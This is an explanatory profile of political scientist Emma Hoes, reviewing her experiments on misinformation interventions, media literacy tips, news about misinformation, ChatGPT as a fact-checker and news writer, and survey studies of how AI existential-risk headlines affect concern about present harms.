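# Emma Hoes: from misinformation research to public opinion on AI risk

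## Who is Emma Hoes, and what did the doctoral research ask?

Emma Hoes is a political scientist at the University of Zurich who studies how people respond to false information, to warnings about it and to news about artificial intelligence (AI). People who follow AI know Hoes mainly for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that headlines about AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms such as bias and job loss. Much of Hoes's earlier research dealt with misinformation, meaning false or misleading information, whether or not anyone spreads it on purpose.

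### Education and posts

Hoes has a master's degree in political communication from the University of Amsterdam and another in political science from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, according to the University of Zurich's *Emma Hoes* page. Hoes began a doctorate at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence in 2018 and defended the thesis, *The remedy worse than the sickness?* (2021), on 7 October 2021.

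The examining board consisted of Hanspeter Kriesi and Arnout van de Rijt of the EUI, Andrew Guess of Princeton University and Jason Reifler of the University of Exeter. Guess, Reifler and Brendan Nyhan had published a 2020 study of Americans' exposure to untrustworthy websites during the 2016 election. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) later cited that study in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* as evidence that misinformation reaches few people and has little effect on them. The communication researcher Magdalena Wojcieszak, a frequent co-author of Hoes's, also worked on the 2024 paper.

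By the time of the defence, Hoes had spent nine months as a postdoctoral researcher in the University of Zurich's Department of Political Science. The post, which began in January 2021, is part of PRODIGI, a digital democracy project funded by the European Research Council. Hoes still teaches in the department, and the university lists a weekly course under her name from 15 September to 15 December 2026.

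Hoes has also worked one day a week for the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies the effects of science and technology on society. The work involves helping to set up the Values Monitor (*Waardenmonitor*), and in particular developing its methods. The monitor is meant to map how the Dutch population views particular developments in science, technology and innovation. The institute's undated *Dr. Emma Hoes* page mentions ChatGPT, so it dates from the end of 2022 at the earliest. The University of Zurich's *Curriculum vitae* page for Hoes does not list the institute, and it is unclear whether Hoes still works there in 2026.

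### The thesis

In the thesis, Hoes argued that the attention to misinformation and the measures against it are out of proportion to the problem. In this view, misinformation may do less harm than the alarm about it implies, and the alarm may also do some harm.

Hoes therefore compared misinformation itself, news coverage of misinformation, partisan news and a lesson in media literacy to find out which does most to create misperceptions (beliefs in false claims), lower trust and increase scepticism. In this research, scepticism means disbelief in true claims. Someone who doubts an accurate report after reading a warning about fake news has become more sceptical in this sense. This is a spillover effect, a change in beliefs or attitudes that the makers of a message did not intend.

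Hoes's doctoral research builds on a study of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which examined whether exposure to the media during the campaign changed how people intended to vote. For the majority, it did not. This agrees with the theory of minimal effects, an old theory in communication research that the media seldom change people's political opinions. Hoes inferred that false stories in the media can influence people only if the media influence people at all. This raised the questions of why false stories in a referendum campaign received so much attention if the campaign didn't change most people's voting intentions, and what justified intervening against those stories.

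The inference is reasonable but has gaps. Positions on leaving the European Union were hard to shift because people had been arguing about the subject for decades. Opinions about unfamiliar factual claims, and trust in institutions, may shift far more easily. Hoes's later chapters depend on that difference, since in them news coverage of misinformation does appear to affect trust. The finding also concerns only the majority, and a minority could decide a vote as close as that one.

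In later work, Hoes and colleagues counted the articles in major US newspapers that used the terms "fake news", "misinformation" or "disinformation", and found 1,979 in 2010 and 9,012 in 2017. For the size of the problem itself, Hoes (2026) used an estimate by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier in *The Cure Worse than the Disease?*, a talk with almost the same title as the thesis. They estimated that unreliable news makes up about 5 per cent of the news people consume in Western democracies and about 0.15 per cent of their whole media diet. The second number is much smaller because most of what people watch and read is not news.

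But an average share of 0.15 per cent does not show how much damage misinformation does. Nir Grinberg and colleagues, who studied Twitter during the 2016 US election, found that engagement with fake news was extremely concentrated, and that the people most likely to engage with it were conservative, older and absorbed in political news. A small group can also cause a great deal of trouble. Hoes and colleagues attribute public worry to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and to clusters of communities that refused COVID vaccines, and neither required most citizens to believe anything false. The case that this worry is disproportionate is strongest for the typical citizen.

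Hoes first tested the claim that alarm about misinformation does harm of its own with a survey experiment in Poland. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different material, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the material. Hoes compared the effects of misinformation with those of news coverage about misinformation.

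A companion study in the United States made the same comparison with different data, combining a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, with records of the websites they had visited. Hoes concluded from the two studies that journalists who try to raise awareness of misinformation may lower trust in the media and in scientists, discourage people from informing themselves, and possibly distort belief in accurate information.

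In the American data, partisan news fostered misperceptions, but visits to untrustworthy websites did not. If that is right, campaigns against fake-news sites focus on the wrong source, or at least the smaller one. A weakness of web records is that people choose what they read, so someone who already holds false beliefs may seek out partisan outlets that share them. Repeated surveys help by showing which came first, but they cannot rule out another cause of both the reading and the beliefs.

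*(Media Attention to) Misinformation Can Undermine Trust in Scientists*, a later paper by Hoes, Gessler and colleagues on the same question, helps show how firm the finding about trust is. It paired an experiment on 1,670 Americans, who saw mock social media posts, with web records and repeated surveys from another 804. In the experiment, according to the preprint's abstract, misinformation and news coverage of it both increased misperceptions, but neither lowered trust. In the web records, neither kind of exposure affected misperceptions, but both predicted lower trust in scientists, with less consistent results for trust in the media and university professors. The American evidence for a loss of trust therefore comes from the part of the study that did not randomly assign what people saw.

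A second difficulty is that the web records show people seldom came across news coverage of misinformation, just as they seldom visited untrustworthy sites. Hoes argues against alarm about misinformation on the grounds that falsehoods cannot do widespread harm if few people see them, and the same reasoning applies to warnings about misinformation.

In the last of the four studies, Hoes tested whether a media literacy intervention helped students at a Dutch high school judge the reliability of true and false news items. Hoes studied the students in a natural setting rather than through a survey experiment, and analysed the results using difference-in-differences. This method estimates the effect of the lesson by taking the change over time in a group that received it and subtracting the change over the same period in a group that did not. In an invented example, correct answers rise from 60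 to 72 per cent among students with the lesson and from 58 to 63 per cent among students without it. The estimated effect is 12 minus 5, or 7 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the lesson, which no one can observe directly.

The lesson improved the students' accuracy. This fits rather badly with the title of the thesis, and Hoes therefore concluded only that *some* interventions may do more harm than good by further lowering trust in institutions on which democracy depends. The argument is worded more broadly, using "the coverage of misinformation" to mean both media attention and deliberate interventions, but the harm in these studies came from media attention, and the one lesson tested was a success. The thesis left it to later experiments to test whether fact-checks and short lists of tips also have hidden downsides.

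Hoes has kept the same general outlook since, as the 2026 talk shows, and describes the work on the social network Bluesky as "Challenging alarmist views on AI and disinformation". A researcher with a declared position has even more reason to set the rules of a test in advance, as Hoes and the co-authors did in the published experiments.

### How to read the experiments

Researchers preregister a study by filing a public record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect any data. This makes it hard to try twenty analyses and report only the one that came out well. For the 2024 study of interventions, Hoes and colleagues filed their plan on 22 August 2022, eight days before the first survey began. They later noticed that the plan contained no hypothesis about whether media literacy tips reduce misperceptions, so they added one and said so in the paper.

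The experiments also need a control group that does not see the material being tested. Its answers show what people would have said without seeing it. In the AI study, for instance, the control group saw no headlines.

In the 2024 study, participants rated two false statements and three true ones on a scale from 1 ("Not at all accurate") to 4 ("Very accurate"). Hoes and colleagues used the average rating of the false statements to measure misperceptions. They used the ratings of the true statements to measure scepticism, with lower ratings meaning more scepticism. At reviewers' request, they also calculated discernment, the gap between the ratings of true and false statements.

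They report each effect as a coefficient, which is the difference between the average answer of the people who saw the material and that of the control group, adjusted for characteristics such as age and political interest. One treatment was a fact-check that draws attention to the politician or news outlet behind a false claim. Among American participants, its coefficient for misperceptions was −0.352, which means that people who saw the fact-check rated false statements about a third of a point less accurate than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 4. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true effect, ran from −0.48 to −0.22.

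The P value of that coefficient was 0.001. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the material had no effect. When it is very low, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05. P is not the probability that the finding is wrong, and it does not measure how much an effect matters. The same fact-check raised scepticism among Americans by 0.106, with a P value of 0.029. That effect is also significant, but less than a third as large.

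A threshold of 0.05 also lets through, on average, one in twenty tests of effects that do not exist. This becomes a problem when a study tests many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 for their three AI experiments, and if all 69 had been false, three or four would still have passed by chance, on average. They therefore report both the ordinary P value and one adjusted to set a stricter standard. One result in their third experiment had a P value of 0.04 before the adjustment and 0.25 after it.

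## What happened when Hoes tested the remedies for misinformation?

Hoes's thesis left open whether fact-checks and short lists of tips for spotting misinformation have unintended harmful effects. In the autumn of 2022, Hoes and colleagues tested both, along with news coverage of misinformation, in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Several of the remedies made Americans and Poles more likely to doubt false claims, but several also increased their doubt about true ones. In Hong Kong, none had a statistically significant effect on belief in either kind of claim.

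### The 2024 study

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six treatments or to a control group. Each treatment consisted of two posts on a mock Facebook page, where participants could react and comment much as on the real site. Three treatments imitated remedies already in use, and the other three were versions of these with one element changed.

Fact-checkers such as the American site PolitiFact usually name the politician or news outlet behind a false claim. Hoes and colleagues suspected that blaming someone lowers trust, so their redesigned fact-checks focused on the claim itself. The usual media literacy tips, such as Facebook's "10 Tips to Spot Fake News", teach people to recognise false stories, while the redesigned tips taught them to recognise political bias. Journalists usually warn about misinformation without saying how common it is, and the redesigned news coverage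 added that misinformation is not widespread.

After seeing the posts, participants judged the accuracy of true and false statements and rated their trust in seven institutions, including journalists, scientists and the government, from 1 to 7. The researchers invented the false statements so that nobody could have seen them before, but invented claims may not resemble the ones that circulate in real life.

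The table shows the significant differences from the control group. Negative numbers mean people believed false statements less, and positive numbers mean they were more sceptical of true ones. A dash means the paper reports no significant effect.

| Treatment | US: belief in false claims | US: scepticism of true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: scepticism of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
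| Fact-check naming the source | −0.352 | 0.106 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check of the claim only (redesigned) | −0.374 | – | −0.29 | 0.159 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting bias (redesigned) | – | 0.10 | – | 0.16 |
| News coverage without context | −0.142 | 0.125 | – | 0.128 |
| News coverage with context (redesigned) | −0.271 | 0.132 | – | 0.138 |

The paper's abstract is too strong when it says that "all interventions successfully reduce belief in false information" and also damage the credibility of factual information, because the results varied widely by country. The study tested six treatments in three countries, which gives 18 tests of each outcome. Belief in false claims fell significantly in seven, scepticism about factual information rose in eight, and both happened in only four. The ordinary tips for spotting fake news did not significantly raise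 scepticism in any country. Some effects may have been too small for the study to detect, since each American group had only about 290 people.

Most of the treatments changed neither general trust nor trust in any single institution, and Hoes and colleagues rejected all their hypotheses about trust. The experiments found lower belief in particular true statements, which is a narrower result than the general loss of trust announced in a subheading of the University of Zurich's German press release, *Massnahmen gegen Falschinformationen erhöhen auch Skepsis gegenüber zuverlässigen Quellen* (2024).

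Hoes and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the lack of effects in Hong Kong. Only 9.2 per cent of the participants there were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two countries, and younger people may already know more about misinformation and corrections. Political opinions in Hong Kong have also been stable for years. The study's results cannot establish which explanation, if either, is right.

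It is unsafe to compare the size of the Polish effects with the American ones, because either the Polish data use a different numerical scale or the paper's summary of them contains an error. The paper gives an average misperception score of 1.26 for Poland, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) of 1.11. On a scale from 1 to 4, answers with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.84.

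The redesigned versions were disappointing because almost none of the comparisons showed a significant difference from the originals. The fact-check that left out the source looks better in the American results, where it had no significant effect on scepticism, but the pattern is reversed in Poland. One likely reason for the lack of difference is that the changes were too subtle. Hoes and colleagues altered one element at a time so they would know what caused any difference, and more than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had noticed the change. However, the differences were no clearer among those who passed.

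However, a second statistical method gave moderate evidence that the old and new versions do differ, so Hoes and colleagues advise caution about the null result. The press release describes the new versions as slightly better, though without a substantial improvement in people's ability to tell fact from fiction.

When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. A single fact-check therefore seems to do little lasting good or harm, but the researchers did not test the effect of seeing such messages every day.

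The paper originally declared no competing interests. In July 2024, *Author Correction* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) added to the declaration funding from Meta, which the paper had mentioned only in its acknowledgements, and a commercial affiliation of Aitken's. Meta has a stake in the subject because it owns Facebook, which publishes one of the best-known lists of tips. The preregistration and public data make it easier for others to check whether the funding shaped the results.

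### Do the costs outweigh the benefits?

Discernment, one way to weigh the two effects against each other, improves when a message lowers belief in false claims more than belief in true ones. In the United States, only the two fact-checks improved discernment. In Poland nothing did, and news coverage without context made it worse.

By this standard, the American fact-checks succeeded. Hoes and colleagues object that people see far more true news than false, so the harm from even a small rise in scepticism could outweigh the benefit of a larger fall in misperceptions.

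A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much the balance of good and harm depends on the share of news that is false. Hoes estimates that share at 5 per cent for people in Western democracies. At that level, the American fact-check that named the source has a weighted gain of 0.05 × 0.352, or 0.018, and a weighted loss of 0.95 × 0.106, or 0.101, more than five times as large. The two balance when about 23 per cent of the news is false, because 0.106 ÷ (0.106 + 0.352) is about 0.23. The fact-check does more good than harm for the minority of people whose news contains more falsehood than that.

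The calculation assumes that the fact-check affects every story a person sees as much as it affected the statements in the survey. It also assumes that doubting a true story is as harmful as believing a false one, which is questionable. Someone who believes in a fake cure may be seriously harmed, while someone who is slightly less sure of an accurate report about the budget probably won't be. If believing a falsehood is about six times as harmful, the fact-check breaks even at 5 per cent.

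The estimate for scepticism is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.20. At the bottom of that range, the weighted loss is about 0.01, which is smaller than the gain. The rarity of false news is a good reason to measure effects on true news, but these data are too limited to show that fact-checking does net harm.

### Does news coverage of misinformation lower trust?

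The evidence against news coverage of misinformation is stronger than the evidence against fact-checks. Both versions of the coverage made Americans and Poles more sceptical of true claims, and neither improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones in either country. Hoes has also argued that such coverage erodes trust in the people and institutions that supply reliable information, but the evidence for that is weaker.

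The main source is *(Media Attention to) Misinformation can Undermine Trust in Scientists* (*Political Behavior*, 2025). It linked media coverage of misinformation to lower trust in scientists only in its web-tracking data, which cannot establish cause. Its experiment found no loss of trust. The slides for Hoes's 2026 talk in Aarau, Switzerland, omit this qualification and present the loss of trust as an established effect of the coverage.

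Neither this experiment nor the ones from 2022 supports such a firm claim. A defender could reply that trust builds up over years and that a couple of social media posts are too little to change it. The web data would then be better evidence, despite the uncertainty about cause. Researchers would need to vary people's exposure at random over weeks or months to settle the question.

The experiments also produced conflicting results on false beliefs. In the 2022 study, coverage of misinformation made Americans believe false claims less. In the *Political Behavior* experiment, it made them believe false claims more, according to the preprint's abstract, though the published abstract says only that coverage "affect[s]" misperceptions. Repeating a falsehood can make it familiar and therefore more believable, while a general warning can make people doubt whatever they read next. Which effect is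 stronger may depend on how much of the falsehood an article repeats.

Emily Thorson, a political scientist at Syracuse University, found nearly the opposite result on trust. Her study, *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (2024), involved 3,507 Americans. Some saw headlines about misinformation, such as "Google Announces Plan to Combat Spread of Fake News", while others saw headlines about elections or none at all. The misinformation headlines raised trust in the media by about 0.1 on a four-point scale, although Thorson had predicted they would lower it.

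Thorson then ran a second experiment on a representative sample of 2,118 Americans, this time without headlines. Thorson asked some people how closely they followed news about misinformation before they rated their trust in various media, and asked the others afterwards. Being asked first raised trust in print news and lowered trust in news on social media. It also lowered people's estimate of the share of print news that is misinformation, from 30.3 to 27.6 per cent.

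Thorson's proposed explanation is that journalists mostly blame social media for misinformation, so readers come to value newspapers as a protection against it. In a small exploratory study, 240 people were asked what makes a news source trustworthy. Of those who had read headlines about misinformation, 58 per cent mentioned professional standards, such as checking sources, compared with 45 per cent of those who had read headlines about elections.

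These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that coverage of misinformation makes people distrust everything. But they do not rule out a rise in scepticism, because Thorson asked about kinds of media, while Hoes and colleagues asked about individual statements. A reader could trust newspapers more and still become warier of a claim in a survey. Thorson also did not test fact-checks, and cites an experiment by Ingrid Bachmann and Sebastián Valenzuela in which they reduced misperceptions but lowered trust in news.

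### Helping people find reliable news

If existing remedies teach people to be suspicious, an obvious alternative is to teach them what to trust. In her slides, Hoes describes this as a move from "minimizing the bad" to "maximizing the good", with the aim "not only to fight falsehoods, but to strengthen trust in reliable information".

Whether this is the right priority depends on which mistake people make more often. According to *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), interventions should encourage scepticism if people are too gullible, but should encourage trust in reliable information if they are too sceptical.

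In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) compared three sets of tips in a preregistered experiment on 3,919 Americans. One set encouraged suspicion and began "Be sceptical of headlines". Another began "Be trusting of news" and told readers that most stories are reliable. The third combined the two approaches, for example by pointing out that some sources have a record of accuracy and others of exaggeration.

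All three sets of tips improved discernment, both in how accurate people judged stories to be and in which ones they were willing to share. The trusting tips worked mainly by increasing belief in true news, the sceptical tips by reducing belief in false news, and the mixed tips by doing both. The trusting tips also raised trust in traditional media. The experiment suggests that sceptical tips leave out something useful, but it doesn't show that they are a mistake, because the three sets had very similar effects overall.

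The researchers also varied the share of true news in the experiment. The purely trusting and purely sceptical tips worked best when 50 per cent of the news was true, and the mixed tips worked best when 75 per cent was true. Altay and colleagues recommend the mixed tips partly because 75 per cent was the most realistic share they tested. That share is still well below the roughly 95 per cent implied by Hoes's own estimate.

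Other studies of tips have also had mixed results. Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026), in *Brief and Effective*, found that tips improved discernment in a representative sample of Slovaks, who judged news about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. But in the American study *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, the intervention made people more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. The same paper cites earlier evidence that the benefits of tips can last several weeks, longer than any Hoes and colleagues found in 2022.

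Tips rely on people to apply them. A more direct approach is to show people reliable news and see what they learn. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) tried this in a field experiment with 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany in March 2024. The experiment took place in people's ordinary lives rather than inside a survey.

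The researchers asked participants to follow two accounts for two weeks and turn on notifications. A randomly chosen group was given news accounts: France Info and the news influencer Hugo Décrypte in France, and the newspapers *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Germany. The control group followed accounts on subjects such as cooking, cinema or art. Before and after the two weeks, participants took a news quiz and judged true and false stories. The second survey included events from those two weeks.

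The news group's quiz scores rose by 0.12 of a question more than the control group's, or about one extra correct answer for every eight people. Discernment improved by roughly 0.06 standard deviations and trust in the news by 0.13. By comparison, the American fact-check that named the source reduced belief in false claims by about 0.4 standard deviations, though Hoes and colleagues measured that effect straight after people had read it. The authors call the effects of following the news small.

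Discernment improved because people believed more true stories, while their belief in false stories did not change significantly. This is the reverse of what a fact-check does, and it avoids the side effect that worried Hoes in the earlier study. Participants did not feel better informed, although they were. Their interest in politics and their feelings about parties and foreign countries changed little.

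Notifications may explain much of the effect. The effects were larger among people who followed both accounts and turned notifications on, and were not significant among those who followed the accounts without notifications. But participants chose whether to turn them on, and those who did may have been keener to begin with. It is also unclear how many people would follow the news without a researcher asking them to, although 51 per cent of the news group said they were unlikely to unfollow the accounts afterwards.

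The University of Zurich lists another 2025 paper by Hoes, *News Informs and Boosts Discernment*, whose subtitle describes it as a replication in France and Germany. The method needs trustworthy outlets that post on the platforms people use, and both countries have strong public broadcasters. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), including Wojcieszak, have since tried to reach people who do not follow the news at all. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, they used Instagram advertisements to show these people verified information about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and elections.

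## How did misinformation research lead to the study of AI?

Hoes's work on misinformation and AI came together in PRODIGI ("Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy"), a University of Zurich project led by Fabrizio Gilardi that Hoes joined while finishing the thesis. The AI risk experiments are part of this project. Its records show that Gilardi planned from the start to test how descriptions of a technology affect public opinion, and that the project later took up AI as a case. The records don't include Hoes's personal reasons for turning to AI. The similar questions Hoes asked about both subjects suggest a reason, but this is an inference.

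### What is "problem definition"?

Gilardi writes in *Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy (PRODIGI)* that "no issue inherently requires political responses." Someone first has to argue that a situation is a problem, define what kind of problem it is and say what the government should do about it. Political scientists call this problem definition. Gilardi's example is digital technology. People who see it as a threat to democracy call for stricter regulation, while people who think it helps citizens take part in politics warn that tighter rules will stifle innovation.

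Rival accounts of a technology's dangers suit this kind of research because each implies a different remedy. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may want limits on the most powerful systems. Someone who worries about biased hiring software may want inspections of the programs employers already use. Both dangers could be real, but politicians have limited time, so people who stress one may see the other as competition.

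The original project description does not mention AI. It appears in *Identifying threats and opportunities in the digital democracy* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of EU-funded research. Gilardi applied for the grant in a 2019 funding round, and the project ran from January 2021 to December 2025, according to the University of Zurich. The plan was to develop a theory of problem definition, build methods to measure it in large collections of text, study the United States and Germany, and run survey experiments in both countries. The specific issues were to be chosen later.

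AI appears in a later progress report, CORDIS's *Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy*, which covers January 2024 to June 2025. The report lists AI as one of the project's cases, alongside encryption and content moderation (platforms' decisions about which posts to remove or restrict). It also describes the dispute between people who warn that generative AI threatens humanity's existence and people who consider the risks real but more immediate and limited. It adds that survey experiments can show how such narratives influence opinion. The report is the clearest documentary link between the project and Hoes's AI experiments. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably explains why AI became a case, though neither document gives this explanation.

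CORDIS also lists the AI risk paper among the project's publications. But the same list includes a paper on cryptocurrency news and market prices, so the listing doesn't show that Gilardi had planned the AI risk paper from the start.

### Does bad press change what technology companies do?

One of the listed studies, published in *Political Communication* in 2025, examined whether criticism of technology companies has practical consequences. Nahema Marchal, Hoes and five colleagues collected articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that 26 US and British news outlets had published between 2005 and the start of 2021, and kept 19,560 relevant ones that named a platform in the headline. A computer program classified the articles by whether they judged the platform negatively, and was right about 80 per cent of the time. About a third of the articles were negative, and most of those were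 about Facebook. Negative coverage increased after 2018, when newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data.

The researchers compared this coverage with 252 changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines. They expected pressure to build over time, so they added up the negative coverage since each platform's last policy change. Each extra unit of negative coverage went with a 6 per cent relative increase in the chance of a policy change at any given time, so a weekly chance of, say, 10 per cent would rise to 10.6 per cent. The link was strongest in the first three months after the previous change and lasted about 32 weeks.

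Marchal, Hoes and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot establish that bad press causes policy changes. A scandal itself might lead a company to change its rules, whether or not newspapers criticise the company. The researchers also tested whether policy changes lead to bad press and found no sign that they do. But they did not examine what the changes were, so a platform that weakened its privacy rules counted the same as one that strengthened them.

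The study also found that more news about regulatory action was associated with a lower chance of policy change, which is hard to explain. Its running totals for different kinds of news all restart after each policy change and then grow together, so their effects are difficult to separate.

The study supports the idea that public criticism matters to technology companies, but it measured how critical the coverage was, not which danger it described. To test whether the choice of danger matters, researchers need to control what people read, as Hoes and Gilardi later did with headlines about AI.

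### AI as a fact-checker and a writer of news

In her first work on AI, Hoes treated it as a possible remedy for misinformation. A professional may need hours or days to check a claim (Quelle and Bovet, 2024), so a program that does it in seconds would be useful. In 2023 Hoes, Sacha Altay and Juan Bermeo tested ChatGPT on claims that PolitiFact had already checked. They told it to use clear language such as "true" and "false". According to the preprint's original title, ChatGPT "nails 72% of 12,000 verified claims".

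That leaves more than 3,000 claims wrong. With only two possible answers, random guessing would get about half right. PolitiFact's verdicts were also public, so ChatGPT's training data may have included some of them, which would make the test easier than checking a new claim.

The wording of the question also affected the results. Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task*, tried the same instruction on claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. ChatGPT got 80.3 per cent right. When the researchers instead told it to ask and answer five questions about each claim before judging it, the score rose to 85.6 per cent.

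These numbers come from a 2023 model and are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The paper remained a preprint. Altay, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich, lists it under "File drawer", researchers' usual phrase for unpublished work, with the more modest title *Leveraging ChatGPT for Efficient Fact-Checking*.

Later researchers set a harder test by asking models to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, an undated Stanford summary, describes the study, which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims.

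Even an accurate fact-checker may not help the people who use it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a preregistered experiment on how fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 affect people's belief in political headlines and their willingness to share them. These fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Hoes and colleagues had earlier asked a similar question about fact-checks by humans, measuring belief in both true and false claims.

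Hoes also worked on a study of news written by AI. In a 2023 survey in Switzerland, only 29 per cent of people said they would read news written entirely by AI. People might be reluctant because they think such articles are worse. Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland, reported in *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*. Hoes helped to design the study and write the paper, while others on the team ran the experiment and analysed the data.

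Each participant read two excerpts of up to 150 words about Swiss politics. One group read articles by journalists at the public broadcaster SRF. A second group read ChatGPT's rewrites of those articles. A third read new articles that ChatGPT wrote from only the original title and opening summary. Participants rated the excerpts before learning how they were produced.

The three groups gave almost the same ratings for expertise, readability and credibility. Gilardi and colleagues could rule out differences larger than 0.2 points on a 1-to-5 scale. But the ratings measure how credible the articles seemed, not whether they were accurate. Participants had no originals to compare them with, and ChatGPT had little information to work from when writing the new articles.

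The researchers then told participants who or what had written the excerpts and asked whether they wanted to continue reading. Compared with participants who had read journalists' work, those who had read rewritten articles scored 0.57 of a point higher on willingness to continue, and those who had read articles written entirely by ChatGPT scored 0.70 higher. The researchers had predicted the opposite for the rewritten articles. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to read AI-generated news in future.

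Curiosity is the most likely explanation. People who have just learned that a program wrote an article may want to look for signs of it, and the group with human-written articles had no such surprise. The researchers seem to have become more cautious about this result over time. In 2024 Hoes shared a version on Bluesky titled *Disclosure of AI-Generated News Increases Engagement but Does Not Reduce Aversion*. In the June 2026 version, due to appear in *Scientific Reports*, the researchers use a neutral title and warn against concluding that disclosure builds trust.

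This work overlapped with the AI risk experiments, so Hoes was studying AI as both a source and a subject of news. The Swiss experiment took place in May 2024, the same month as the second of the three risk experiments, and the same ethics approval covers them all.

### The call for research on AI narratives

In October 2024 Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Abraham Bernstein, Steffen Staab and Anita Gohdes published the comment *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Hoes was not an author. According to Hertie School's summary of the comment, *Anita Gohdes* (2024), news about AI surged in 2023, largely because of generative AI, and 46 per cent of the articles about generative AI were negative.

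The comment distinguishes four narratives:

- The existential risk narrative warns that future AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.
- The effective accelerationist narrative favours rapid development, on the view that AI will help solve global problems and that its risks are minimal.
- The immediate risks narrative gives priority to present problems, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), environmental damage and unequal access to technology.
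- The balanced risks narrative calls for policies that deal with both existential and immediate risks.

Gilardi and his co-authors argue that these narratives may serve commercial, political or other interests. They warn that a dominant narrative can distort policy and research priorities at the expense of less publicized concerns. They therefore call for independent research into the narratives' origins and effects.

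The distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to AI's existential risks reduces concern for its immediate harms, is a narrower version of this warning. It is easier to test because researchers can show people headlines and measure their concerns. But the comment's warning is about the priorities of governments and researchers, which could change even if public opinion did not.

Hoes and Gilardi could not have run their experiments in response to the published comment, because the first began on 1 February 2024 and the third on 13 June, four months before the comment appeared. They cite the comment in their 2025 paper to support the statement that too little is known about the effects of AI narratives. Both publications probably grew out of Gilardi's work on problem definition. Gilardi had also given a talk with the project's title at a seminar, and Bernstein, Gohdes and colleagues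 wrote the seminar's report with Staab. The other authors may have taken up the idea there, though that is a guess.

### The same question about side effects

Method is the strongest link between Hoes's research on misinformation and on public opinion about AI risk. In a statement on the University of Zurich website, Hoes expresses interest in whether measures against problems such as misinformation work, and especially in whether they have "unintended spill-over effects". To detect such effects, a researcher measures both the belief a message is meant to change and the beliefs it is meant to leave unchanged.

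Hoes has also applied this test to misinformation research. Researchers who show people false claims usually debrief them afterwards by explaining the deception. In 2026, Hoes and Altay published a comparison of general and specific debriefings. Hoes wrote in a summary on Bluesky that only specific debriefings reduced belief in the false information, but both kinds slightly reduced belief in true information.

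The AI risk experiments used the same approach. The main test was whether headlines about catastrophe lowered concern about something else, since they might be expected to raise concern about catastrophe itself. Hoes and Gilardi also measured belief in conspiracies, belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI and the importance people gave to other social issues. A warning that AI may destroy humanity could conceivably make people more suspicious in general or make other problems seem less urgent. These questions would have fitted easily into one of Hoes's misinformation studies.

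The third experiment dropped these measures to concentrate on AI's risks and benefits. The paper's main text gives no results for them, so it leaves open whether talk of AI catastrophe encourages conspiracy beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so other researchers can look into this.

In the misinformation studies, the researchers knew which statements were true, so they could call a fall in belief in them harmful. The comparison with AI is limited because there is no agreed correct level of concern about AI bias or job loss. A fall in concern would show that the headlines had distracted people, but whether it was harmful would depend on how serious those problems are.

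On her Bluesky profile, Hoes opposes alarmism about both AI and disinformation. Others in the Zurich group had already connected the two subjects. Altay gave a talk at the university in 2022 about "challenging alarmist narratives on misinformation". A year later, Felix Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown, in a paper that appears on PRODIGI's publication list. In January 2025, Hoes recommended a *Guardian* article on screen use, calling it a "refreshing read" and quoting its claim that the panic about technology rests on "vibes" rather than evidence.

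Despite this outlook, Hoes has reported alarming results. In October 2025, Hoes announced a preprint on sexually explicit deepfakes of politicians. The images damaged politicians in almost every respect, even when people realised they were fake, and the effects were stronger for male than for female candidates.

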